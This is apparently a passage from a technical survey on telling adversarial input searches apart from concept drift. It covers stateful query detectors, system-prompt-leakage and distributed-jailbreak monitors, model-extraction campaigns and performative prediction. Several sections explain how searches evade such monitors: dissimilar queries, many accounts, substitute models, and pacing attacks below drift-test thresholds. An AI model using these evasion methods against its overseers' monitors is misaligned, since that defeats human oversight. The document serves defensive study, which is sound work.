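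A value drawn uniformly at random from the same range lands in the unit that contains the boundary once in a thousand draws on average. Halving is faster because each query uses the answers to all the earlier ones. The advantage grows with the size of the range. A range of a million units takes 20 halvings, while a random draw would hit the right unit once in a million draws on average.

If the classifier also returned a score that rose in a straight line with the number, two queries would reveal the whole line. Services that return only a verdict therefore reveal less. Halving also relies on consistent answers, so it can fail if the classifier answers partly at random or the operator moves the boundary during the search.

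Real inputs have many features, and 100 features with ten possible values each give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed that having so many combinations doesn't protect a linear classifier, which rejects an input x if w·x > T for some list of weights w and threshold T.

They replaced the fixed limit on changes with a cost. Let x* be the version the attacker would most like to send. Then the cost of sending x instead is

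a(x) = a_1|x_1 − x*_1| + ... + a_n|x_n − x*_n|

where a_i says how much the attacker minds a change in feature i. For a spammer, deleting the product's name costs more than deleting most other words. The attacker wants an accepted input with the lowest possible cost, and starts with one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects.

Lowd and Meek proved that, if the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest cost with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Changing a single feature of an input takes it across a linear boundary at most once, so the attacker can search for each feature's crossing point by repeatedly halving the range of values. The crossing points give the features' relative weights. At 20 queries per feature, 100 features need about 2,000 queries.

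The attacker may not need to know the classifier in full, because finding one good way past it is easier than learning the whole boundary. When every feature is either present or absent, determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method always works. But Lowd and Meek also proved that if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find an accepted input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

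Some classifiers reveal much less. If a classifier accepts only two inputs in the entire space and the attacker knows the one that is less useful to them, its answers don't indicate where the more useful one is, so the attacker has to guess.

To test the theory in practice, they simulated searches against two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters were strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from a list and see whether the message got through. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries and changed 10 to 34 words. In more than half of the completed searches, the number of changed words was within 17% of the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above it. But 16.3% of the searches against one filter and 27.6% against the other failed at the outset,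 because changing words in the body of the message never changed its classification.

These filters were simple by today's standards, and the search method was designed for ease of proof, so the query counts are weak evidence of how many queries a skilled attacker would need. The simulated attacker also faced filters that never changed during a search and got a reliable answer to every query, advantages that a real attacker may lack. Lowd and Meek left open whether an attacker's knowledge of a filter would still be useful if the operator retrained it often.

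### The trace of a search

A search with thousands of queries leaves a pattern that the operator can look for. In the halving example, the last four queries lie within four units of each other in a range a thousand units wide. Ordinary users' values would rarely be so close together.

Searches against neural networks, whose boundaries are curved, leave a similar trace. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The attacker moves towards the boundary in small steps, so each query resembles the last. If the response contains only a verdict, the attacker also has to try many points around the current input to find which direction to move in. The sequence of queries therefore looks suspicious even if no single query does.

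Stateful detection uses the query record, which is the stored history of who sent which inputs, in what order and with what responses. Chen and colleagues developed an early example for image classifiers. Their detector uses a neural network E to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, in such a way that a slightly rotated or shifted copy gets nearly the same list as the original. For each new query q, the detector finds the k nearest earlier queries from the same account, q_1 to q_k, and computes the average distance:

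D(q) = (‖E(q) − E(q_1)‖ + ... + ‖E(q) − E(q_k)‖) / k

It raises an alarm if D(q) falls below a threshold. Averaging over several neighbours prevents an alarm when a user sends the same picture twice. With k = 5, the distances for a repeated picture might be 0, 9, 10, 10 and 11, which average 8. In an adversarial search, all five might be below 1.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would cause an alarm if the pictures arrived in random order. After an alarm, the service closes the account either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out what triggered the alarm. They therefore measured the defence's strength by how many accounts an attacker would need to complete a search.

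Li and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in this design. The neural network that measures similarity is hard to train, so the detector had been built only for small datasets. The detector also clears its history after each alarm, because comparing queries takes a lot of computation. It therefore recognises only a small share of the queries in a search, and a persistent attacker can continue from a new account. Their system, Blacklight, keeps one store for all users and rejects each suspicious query instead of closing the account.

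A shared store has to be fast to search, so Blacklight reduces each picture to a compact fingerprint. It first rounds the brightness values coarsely, so tiny changes usually disappear. Then it cuts the picture into short segments and applies a one-way hash to each, producing a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the segment. Identical segments get identical codes, so two pictures that differ in a few places still share most of their codes. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with an old one, Blacklight treats the new query as part of an adversarial input search.

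In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacks needed thousands of queries to succeed, but Blacklight detected all but one attack after two to six queries. The exception, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture of the target class and took just under 40 queries on average to detect. Blacklight recognised more than 90% of the queries from the other attacks, compared with less than 2% for the earlier detector. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it recognised, whereas persistent attackers succeeded against the earlier detector in 78% to 100% of cases.

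### The trade-off with false alarms

A detector that flags similar queries will sometimes flag harmless ones. The operator can reduce these false alarms by requiring greater similarity, but the detector will then miss more adversarial searches. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions, two limits on how well any such detector can perform.

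Their simpler theorem is easiest to follow when each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs cluster around whole numbers, with each input belonging to a different cluster. The detector rounds every input to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier input rounded to the same one. The attacker takes an ordinary input and adds random changes with standard deviation β to learn how the classifier responds nearby. Then

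detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the probability that a change is larger than 0.5, which is enough to move an input from the middle of one rounding interval into another. The limits for three sizes of change are:

| Typical size of change (β) | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest detection rate at 10% false positives |
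|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

A higher false positive rate does allow more detection, but in this model the size of the attacker's changes matters far more.

For inputs with d features, Hooda and colleagues raise that factor to the power d. This gives the probability that all d features round differently, but one differing feature is enough to avoid a match. Their upper limit on the detection rate is still valid, but it is much too high. With ten features, β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, their limit is over 99.99%, while the same reasoning with the correct probability gives about 2%. Exact matching after rounding is therefore a much weaker defence in this model than the published formula suggests.

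Their more general theorem covers detectors that measure a distance between features, as Chen and colleagues' does. It assumes that the detector's features can't stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of more than K_U or less than K_L. If M is the average distance between two ordinary inputs, the theorem amounts to

detection rate ≤ P(size of change ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − false positive rate))

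A looser threshold makes more pairs of ordinary inputs count as similar, so the tolerated false positive rate limits how loose the threshold can be. The threshold in turn limits how large a change the detector can still recognise.

This limit is loose. Since K_U/K_L is at least 1, it rules out high detection rates only if the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between unrelated inputs. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the right-hand distance by less than 1%. The theorem shows that a trade-off must exist, but an operator has to measure how severe it is.

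Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA on up to a million pictures from each of two collections. At every setting, more detection came with more false positives, and larger changes to the pictures made the trade-off worse. On the collection with larger pictures, both detectors did poorly once the changes exceeded a fairly small size.

The false alarm rate also depends on the size of the query record. Hooda and colleagues count false positives per pair of ordinary inputs, but a detector with a shared store compares each new input with all the stored ones. If the file service keeps a day's million uploads, a false match in one pair out of a billion can cause false alarms for up to 0.1% of new uploads, or a thousand a day.

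### Better evidence than similarity

Later designs try to improve the trade-off by measuring similarity better or by adding other evidence. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach. It trained an image encoder to give similar lists of numbers to any two altered versions of the same picture, including versions altered to make the encoder fail. The detector recognised over 99% of searches by seven methods within five queries. When it finds a match, it can return the answer it gave to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new. In the halving example, a classifier that gave the same answer to 619.14 as to 621.09, regardless of the true answer, would make the last few steps useless.

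Lee and colleagues added evidence about how queries depend on earlier responses. A surveillance camera may send thousands of nearly identical frames, but the next frame will be the same whatever the classifier returned for the last one. In the halving example, a different response to one query would have changed every later query. The detector looks for the correlations over time that this dependence leaves in the classifier's scores, because it can't go back and change a response to see whether the later queries change.

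Their system first groups similar queries and then checks the scores within each group. Because the second check removes many false alarms, the first can use a looser standard of similarity, which makes it harder to evade. The system found all the searches in their tests, compared with 97% for the best earlier detector, and cut the false positive rate from 0.42 to 0.06. It still raised a false alarm for about one harmless sequence in 17.

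They also describe a detector that looks for accounts with many queries near the decision boundary. It uses the same signal as the margin density that Sethi and Kantardzic proposed for drift, but measures it per account rather than across all traffic. A small search could stand out in one account while hardly affecting the overall count. Lee and colleagues note the drawback that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success.

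### Searches in conversations with language models

Similarity is harder to interpret with language models, because people often rephrase a question several times for ordinary reasons. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tried to distinguish ordinary rephrasing from an attacker's by the pattern of connections between queries. Their system, AdvGuard, protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a language model. The attacker wants the model to reveal these instructions, not to get a harmful input past a classifier, but may work in much the same way, adjusting a request after each response.

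AdvGuard first checks each query by itself, which catches explicit requests for the hidden instructions. It then builds a graph of the session with each query as a point, and links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Repeated reformulations grow into a connected group, while unrelated questions stay isolated. The system adds up the similarities along a group's links and, once the group has at least 30 queries, runs a statistical test to check whether the total is unusually large.

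A long editing session can also produce a large total. AdvGuard therefore passes suspicious groups to a small neural network trained on the shapes of harmless and hostile groups. For example, five queries might form a chain, in which each one resembles the one before, or a star, in which four resemble a single starting query. Both shapes can have the same total, so the network uses information that the total leaves out. Neither shape is hostile in itself, but the network learns which patterns tend to accompany extraction.

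Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods into five sets of harmless ones. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. When they placed it between two of the attacks and the language model, the attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in at most 1% of cases. Both attacks reacted to refusals, but they ran in their standard versions, so the test doesn't show how well AdvGuard would work against an attacker who knew its design.

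One query in ten was hostile in the mixed tests, a far higher share than most services would see. If only one in a thousand were hostile, a detector that caught every hostile query at a false positive rate of 3.4% would be right in only about 3% of its alarms. The share of correct alarms would be much higher at the lower false positive rates that AdvGuard achieved on some of the harmless sets.

### Queries that don't look alike

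All of these detectors rely on similarity between queries, so an attacker can try to evade them by making queries less similar. Wang and colleagues report that an adaptive attack published in 2023 got past the stateful detectors of the time this way. Lee and colleagues found another weakness in Blacklight and similar systems, which use an approximate measure of similarity for speed. Two images can be close by the intended measure but far apart by the approximate one. To fix this, they add randomness to the approximation and keep it secret from the attacker.

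Avoiding resemblance between queries is harder when the attacker needs precision. To locate the boundary to within one unit, the attacker in the halving example eventually has to ask about values a few units apart. An attacker who is content with any accepted value can stop much earlier and leave less evidence. Detection therefore also depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change. If only tiny changes are acceptable, the queries have to be close to one another, but someone who can rearrange a whole program has more freedom to vary them.

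### Many accounts

An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. AdvGuard works within a single session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude cooperation between accounts from its scope. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which studies defences that track each user of a language model over time, likewise assumes that the provider can link each user's activity. It suggests that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for instance by verifying identities or payment details.

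A shared store such as Blacklight's helps if the queries from different accounts are nearly identical. If they share only a purpose, the operator needs a way to combine weaker clues. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for harmful tasks divided among language-model agents in several accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and assigns it to a cluster of related requests from all users. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, another language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

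In simulated traffic, this monitor detected such attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The detection advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic became very large. During two months in which testers tried to defeat it, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The testers reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts, as someone searching for a way past a classifier might.

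Harmless users also act alike, and this limits what any comparison across accounts can achieve. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns to copy a language model by collecting its answers through many accounts. He gives a simple limit for the case in which groups of harmless users sometimes send exactly the kind of queries that the campaign sends. If such a group appears in a given week with probability π, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks without a campaign, then

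detection rate ≤ α/π

If such harmless groups appear in 20% of weeks and the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of all weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks it runs. The monitor can exceed this limit only if it has information that distinguishes the campaign's queries from the harmless ones.

Most campaigns in Khilar's tests were easier to distinguish. He inserted 50 cooperating accounts into real chat traffic and had them send questions from a public dataset. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. His monitors that checked for accounts moving together caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. In larger populations, where they made up 2.5% or less, he found no monitor that combined good detection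 with an acceptable false alarm rate.

Reports from a deployed service show that large-scale coordinated querying happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 each. Khilar cites a later Anthropic report, from September 2026, about a campaign with more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. A fixed prompt that all the accounts used revealed that they were connected.

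The same report describes a much less conspicuous case, in which a company relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account sent about six requests a day, written by real people. Khilar considers such relays the hardest case for a monitor that sees only the queries, because the traffic may be statistically identical to that of ordinary users.

All of these campaigns aimed to copy a model, so they are only indirect evidence about searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Such a search may need far fewer queries, because it can end with the first success, while copying requires many useful answers. A monitor that finds campaigns of millions of exchanges could therefore easily miss it.

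### Searches that leave no record

Some attackers search for an adversarial input without querying the deployed classifier. They train a substitute model for the same task, search for an input that the substitute gets wrong, and submit only that input to the deployed classifier. This can work because models trained for the same task, even on different data, often make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that monitors queries can't, by definition, detect such a search.

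Li and colleagues report that adversarial inputs found on a substitute model succeed less often than those found by querying the target. Lee and colleagues say that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that training a substitute for a complex model is expensive. An attacker who labels the training data by querying the target also leaves a record of those queries. Hooda and colleagues mention a detector that could force such an attacker to use up to 65 accounts to copy a single model.

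Chen and colleagues propose combining their detector with adversarial training on inputs that fool other models, so that inputs found using a substitute model are less likely to fool the classifier. This training does not reveal the search. If the attacker of the file filter searches on a substitute and succeeds, the query record contains a single new upload, which the filter has passed as harmless.

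## Cases between drift and search

A new compiler clearly causes concept drift, and a person who submits variants of a blocked file until one passes is clearly searching, but many real changes are harder to place. Sethi and Kantardzic give three marks of adversarial drift, the change in inputs that attackers cause by adapting to a classifier. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn about it before they try to evade it. Third, attackers intend the change to make the classifier fail, so it counts as adversarial drift only if performance drops.

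None of these marks is both necessary (present in all adversarial drift) and sufficient (present in nothing else), but dependence on the classifier is by far the most useful.

### Changes in the harmful class

Malware authors rewrite their programs for many reasons besides evading filters. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) repeats an older division of these changes into three kinds. In natural evolution, malware authors fix their code, add functions or adapt a program to another environment. In environmental evolution, their compilers and libraries change. In polymorphic evolution, they pack or encrypt their programs to avoid detection. A bug fix can change the harmful class alone even if the programmer never thought of a filter, so a change in that class alone doesn't prove adversarial search.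 It may not even be strong evidence of it. The paper cites a 2023 study by Chow and colleagues, in which harmless Android apps contributed very little to the drift that hurt a classifier.

An attacker can probe a filter with harmless files, or upload them to corrupt the data for its next retraining. If the filter wrongly blocks a harmless program, its developers may rebuild it until it passes. The harmless class then changes because of the filter, even though nobody is attacking the filter.

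### Would another classifier have received the same inputs?

Dependence on the classifier becomes exact as a counterfactual: would the inputs have changed in the same way if the operator had deployed another classifier? Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the notation. Let θ stand for the parameters of a classifier, and let D(θ) be the joint distribution of inputs and labels that arrives when the operator deploys it. They read D(θ) as the result of an intervention, in which someone sets the model to θ and the rest of the world responds. The map D is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of classifiers,

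W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that if ε = 0, every classifier receives the same distribution.

If the file service had run a different filter, the new compiler and the malware author's bug fix would still have spread, but the person submitting variants would have settled on a different file.

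Whether packed malware counts as a response to the filter can depend on whether the alternative is a different filter or no filter. An author who packs a program to get past antivirus products in general would have uploaded the same file whichever filter this service ran, but might not have packed it if there were no filters. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model at all from the effect of replacing one model with another, and notes that Perdomo and colleagues leave out the case with no model. Similarly, an attacker who searches on a substitute model would submit the same first file to any deployed filter, so a deliberate search does not have to depend on the particular filter until the attacker reacts to a rejection.

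Drift can also depend only partly on the learner. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) splits drift into an exogenous term, which has outside causes, and a policy-sensitive term, which comes from the learner's own actions. Both terms can be above zero at once, for example if a compiler is becoming more widely used while someone searches for adversarial inputs.

An ordinary drift detector can't distinguish drift caused by a classifier's predictions from drift that would have happened anyway. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the verdicts experimentally to see whether the inputs changed in response. Their method temporarily replaces the classifier's verdicts with ones assigned in a fixed pattern, like the squares of a checkerboard. It swaps the verdicts after every 1,000 cases, so each region of inputs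 gets each verdict in turn. If inputs become more common wherever they have just received a certain verdict, the verdicts are influencing which inputs arrive.

In simulations without such influence, the method raised a false alarm in at most 20% of runs. When a favourable verdict made similar inputs rarer, it detected the influence in half of the runs, and in all of them when the influence was ten times as strong. It failed completely on credit card data in which 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Harmful files make up an even smaller share of the file filter's inputs, and the method would require the filter's operator to let harmful files through on purpose. Collecting evidence from the query record is safer, although that evidence is weaker.

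Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that a model's influence on its inputs must be detected before the two settle into a steady state. After that, the inputs still depend on the model but no longer change. For example, if attackers adapted to a filter in its first week, comparing this month's inputs with last month's would show no change.

### Does anyone have to want a mistake?

People often adapt to a classifier without meaning to break it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

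In their model, the school publishes a classifier f that returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant who would be rejected changes only if qualifying costs less than 2. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes that had more than 100 books to begin with, and each extra book costs 0.01. If it publishes that rule, a family with no books can buy 101 for 1.01, so everyone gets in. If it demands 300 books, a family with 101 will buy 199 more for 1.99, but a family with 100 would have to spend 2, so it doesn't buy any. The school now accepts the pupils it wanted, but many of their families have had to buy books just to qualify.

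Strategic classification passes the counterfactual test, because a different rule would have led to different purchases. It lacks the other marks of adversarial input search, because the families of good pupils also buy books and are not trying to cause a mistake. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models for this reason, since a good college and a good student both gain from an admission. But when the parents of a weak pupil buy the same books, only the correct label differs, and they are choosing an input that the classifier gets wrong in their favour. That fits the definition of adversarial input search, even though it takes one step and involves no series of queries.

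Even a hostile opponent rarely wants just any mistake. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, point out that a seller wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. They took an image classifier trained on inputs altered to make it fail (adversarial training) and varied what the opponent wanted. The classifier's accuracy was 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any wrong class. Its average accuracy was 58.5% when three wrong classes were useful to the opponent for each true class, and 69.9% when only one was. The permitted changes to the images were the same throughout. The damage a search does therefore varies by degrees with the opponent's aim.

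A search can also happen without any hostile aim, because a tool can select inputs by their verdicts just as an attacker does. For example, a developer's build tool might retry every failed upload with different packaging settings until the service accepts the file. If a virus on the developer's computer infects the program, the tool will search for a harmful file that the filter passes, choosing each attempt based on the last verdict. Nobody who set up the tool meant any harm, but the query record would look much like an attacker's, and the file that gets through would be just as dangerous. The operator might write to the developer instead of closing the account, but would need the same evidence to notice the problem.

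### Predictions that change the outcome

Inputs and labels can depend on a model even when nobody selects them. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a customer and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

In this framework, an operator who keeps retraining always chooses the model that does best on the distribution caused by the previous one:

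θ_new = the θ that minimises E_{D(θ_old)}[loss(Z; θ)]

Suppose 16% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points of actual risk. If the bank predicts 16%, then 19.2% default. After retraining it predicts 19.2%, and 19.84% default. With further retraining the predictions approach 20%, where they are correct and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Even though its predictions are correct, a fifth of the defaults happen only because those predictions raised the borrowers' interest rates.

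Retraining doesn't always converge. In one example from "Performative Prediction", a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is always as wrong as possible. "Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to each new model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.

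An attacker may well violate this condition, because a small change to a filter can lead a search to a very different file. An average over all traffic could hide the violation. With a hundred attack files in a million uploads, ε can be small for the traffic as a whole even if the attack files change a lot in response to the filter.

More recent theorems don't need the condition, but their guarantees are weaker than they seem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability for any map D, as long as they do about as well in the long run as the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm for convex losses that tolerates sudden jumps in D. In both papers, the stable solution is a mixture of models that the operator draws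 from at random, and stability means that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. In the example with the contrary outcome, a mixture of predictions at one half and just below it is stable, but its squared error is about a quarter, the same as from always predicting one half. An operator who reached such a state against an attacker would no longer be chasing the attacker's changes, but would not have gained much protection.

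### One discovery, many copies

A successful input can spread far beyond the person who found it, as jailbreak prompts for language models often do. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how a jailbreak detector performs as such prompts appear and disappear. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, after much relabelling by hand. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 using archived copies of a website where people voted on jailbreaks, drawing ten prompts for each day from the 76 that met their criteria. Half of the draws favoured prompts with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced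 users. Most of the drift in the dataset is therefore reconstructed from changes in popularity rather than observed in what people sent.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on the first month's data and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it caught 95.8%. Retraining every week with correct labels raised this to 99.7%. Retraining every week on the detector's own classifications, without any new human labels, did equally well.

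That success depended on a good start and slow change. When only the first week had human labels, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining on its own labels, compared with 99.8% with correct labels, at a looser false positive rate of 0.3%. With monthly retraining on its own labels, it caught 95.6%, practically the same as without retraining. The self-trained detector also caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak missing from the dataset. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspected jailbreak also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

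The prompts date from 2023, before Piet and colleagues built their detector, so the prompts would have been the same with any other detector. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know of the detector or don't adapt to it. The jailbreaks did depend on the language models of the time, since people had to find new ones as developers trained their models to resist the old ones. The prompts were therefore adversarial drift for the language models but something close to ordinary drift for the detector. The good results for self-training are evidence about how it handles ordinary drift, not about how it would fare once people began testing their prompts against the detector itself.

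In a live system, copied inputs would depend on the classifier indirectly. Suppose one person finds a file by searching and a thousand others upload copies of it. With a different filter, that person would have found a different file, and the others would have copied that one. But each copier's query record may contain only one upload. If the operator retrains the filter to block the file, the copiers must wait for someone to find another. How quickly the traffic adapts then depends on how many people are searching and how fast their discoveries spread.

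### One worst-case method for both

Some methods ignore the cause of a change altogether. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer chooses a set U of distributions around the training data, known as the ambiguity set, and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f_θ(X), Y)]

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the average loss can't exceed this worst case if the distribution after deployment lies in U. This bound holds whether a compiler or an attacker moved the distribution. Because the maximum comes after the choice of θ, the formula also covers an opponent who knows the classifier.

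*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) treats adversarial training as a special case in which each training input can move only within a fixed range. It also describes a method that ignores the worst fraction ρ of the allowed changes to each input. This method becomes adversarial training as ρ approaches 0 and nearly ordinary training as ρ approaches 1. This supports the unified view because it places average and worst-case loss at the ends of one scale.

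The choice of U determines what the method protects against. One common choice limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training data. Distributions in such a set can make existing files more or less frequent but can't contain a file that the training data lack, so this choice suits label shift but doesn't help against a newly found variant. Another choice limits the earth mover's distance. With an average budget of 0.01, every file can move by 0.01, or one file in a hundred can move by 1, so the set includes both small changes to every file and large changes to a few. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and sets of the second kind, but no strong theoretical connection for sets based on divergences such as Kullback–Leibler.

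The developer also has to define the distance, as *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes explicit. This is difficult for programs because the size of a change poorly predicts its effect. A new compiler may move ordinary files further than any sensible limit allows. A new rule about mining programs changes the labels but not the files, so a set that varies only the files will not cover it.

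A very large set would cover more of these cases but would reduce accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier that Ehrenberg and colleagues tested got 79.8% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 93.1% for one trained normally. Their remedy is to restrict the goals that the opponent might have, which works only if the developer guesses those goals correctly. One distance also does not seem to serve every purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that classifiers trained with the earth mover's distance were still much less robust on new data than on their training data. They reduced this problem by using that distance for adversarial changes and adding a Kullback–Leibler limit for sampling error.

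The unified view is right that one formula can describe both problems and that a developer can prepare for both before knowing which will occur. But the developer must specify in advance the set of changes to prepare for. Drift moves outside that set by accident, while an attacker who finds every nearby variant blocked has a reason to look outside it.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Sethi and Kantardzic, Perdomo and colleagues, and Gower-Winter and colleagues all treat shifts caused by a model as a special case of concept drift. This is correct under the broad definition of drift, and it is useful in practice because the operator has to update the classifier either way. Conversely, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the map D covers many other fields of machine learning. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution,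 whenever it is deployed. A new compiler violates that assumption because it changes the data even if the model stays the same. Attackers also violate it if they remember how they beat a filter that the operator brings back a year later.

Several of the differences between drift and search are clearly differences of degree. The inputs can depend on the classifier weakly or strongly, one person or thousands can exploit a mistake, and an opponent can gain from a few kinds of mistake or from all of them. The change can also affect only one class, both equally, or one more than the other.

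A classifier that influences its own inputs, even slightly, differs in kind from one that doesn't, because each update may set off another change in the inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments include adversarial drift that ordinary detectors missed, but they also see an advantage in this influence, because it gives the classifier's designer some control over which drifts can occur.

A search selects inputs by the model's verdicts on them, whether the selector is a criminal, a parent or a build tool. Dependence on the model isn't enough to make something a search, since the bank's defaults also depend on its model. A search can also succeed with a single input, without noticeably changing the distribution. So although adversarial drift is a kind of concept drift, the search behind it isn't.

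## Why a drift detector can miss a deliberate search

Suppose someone tries 500 variants of a blocked file in one day, finds one that passes, and then uploads a hundred copies of it every day. There are four reasons to expect the file service's drift detector to miss this. The search is tiny compared with the rest of the traffic. The file that gets through may look ordinary by the detector's measure. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose files that don't set it off. And the service records the missed files as harmless, so its error count doesn't rise. None of these reasons always applies, and researchers have caught many simulated attacks with tests designed for drift.

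### Searches are small

Let e be the hostile share of the uploads, and assume that the other uploads score as they did before. If F_ord(x) is the share of ordinary files that score x or less, and F_host(x) the same share among hostile files, then the distribution of all scores is

F_new(x) = (1 − e) F_ord(x) + e F_host(x)

and it differs from the old one by

|F_new(x) − F_ord(x)| = e |F_host(x) − F_ord(x)| ≤ e

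because two shares can't differ by more than 1. With 500 hostile queries in a million uploads, the change is at most 0.0005. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two such distributions, needs a gap of about 0.0019 to raise an alarm with samples of that size. A gap of 0.0005 would reach the threshold only with about 15 million files in each sample. That is fifteen days of uploads, and the attacker would have to make 500 queries on every one of those days. For the hundred daily copies that follow the search, each sample would need about 370 million files, or a year of uploads.

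These figures depend on the operator's choice of sample as well as on the attack. If k of the n uploads in the recent sample are hostile, the largest possible gap is k/n, while the KS threshold is 1.358 sqrt(2/n). The gap can reach the threshold only if k is at least about 1.92 sqrt(n):

| Uploads in each sample | Hostile uploads needed | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (one day) | 1,920 | 0.19% |
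| 41,667 (one hour) | 392 | 0.94% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |

A search that a daily test misses could therefore show up in an hourly test, if the attacker made all 500 queries within one hour. But 24 tests a day at the 5% level produce more than one false alarm a day on average, and the attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over a longer period.

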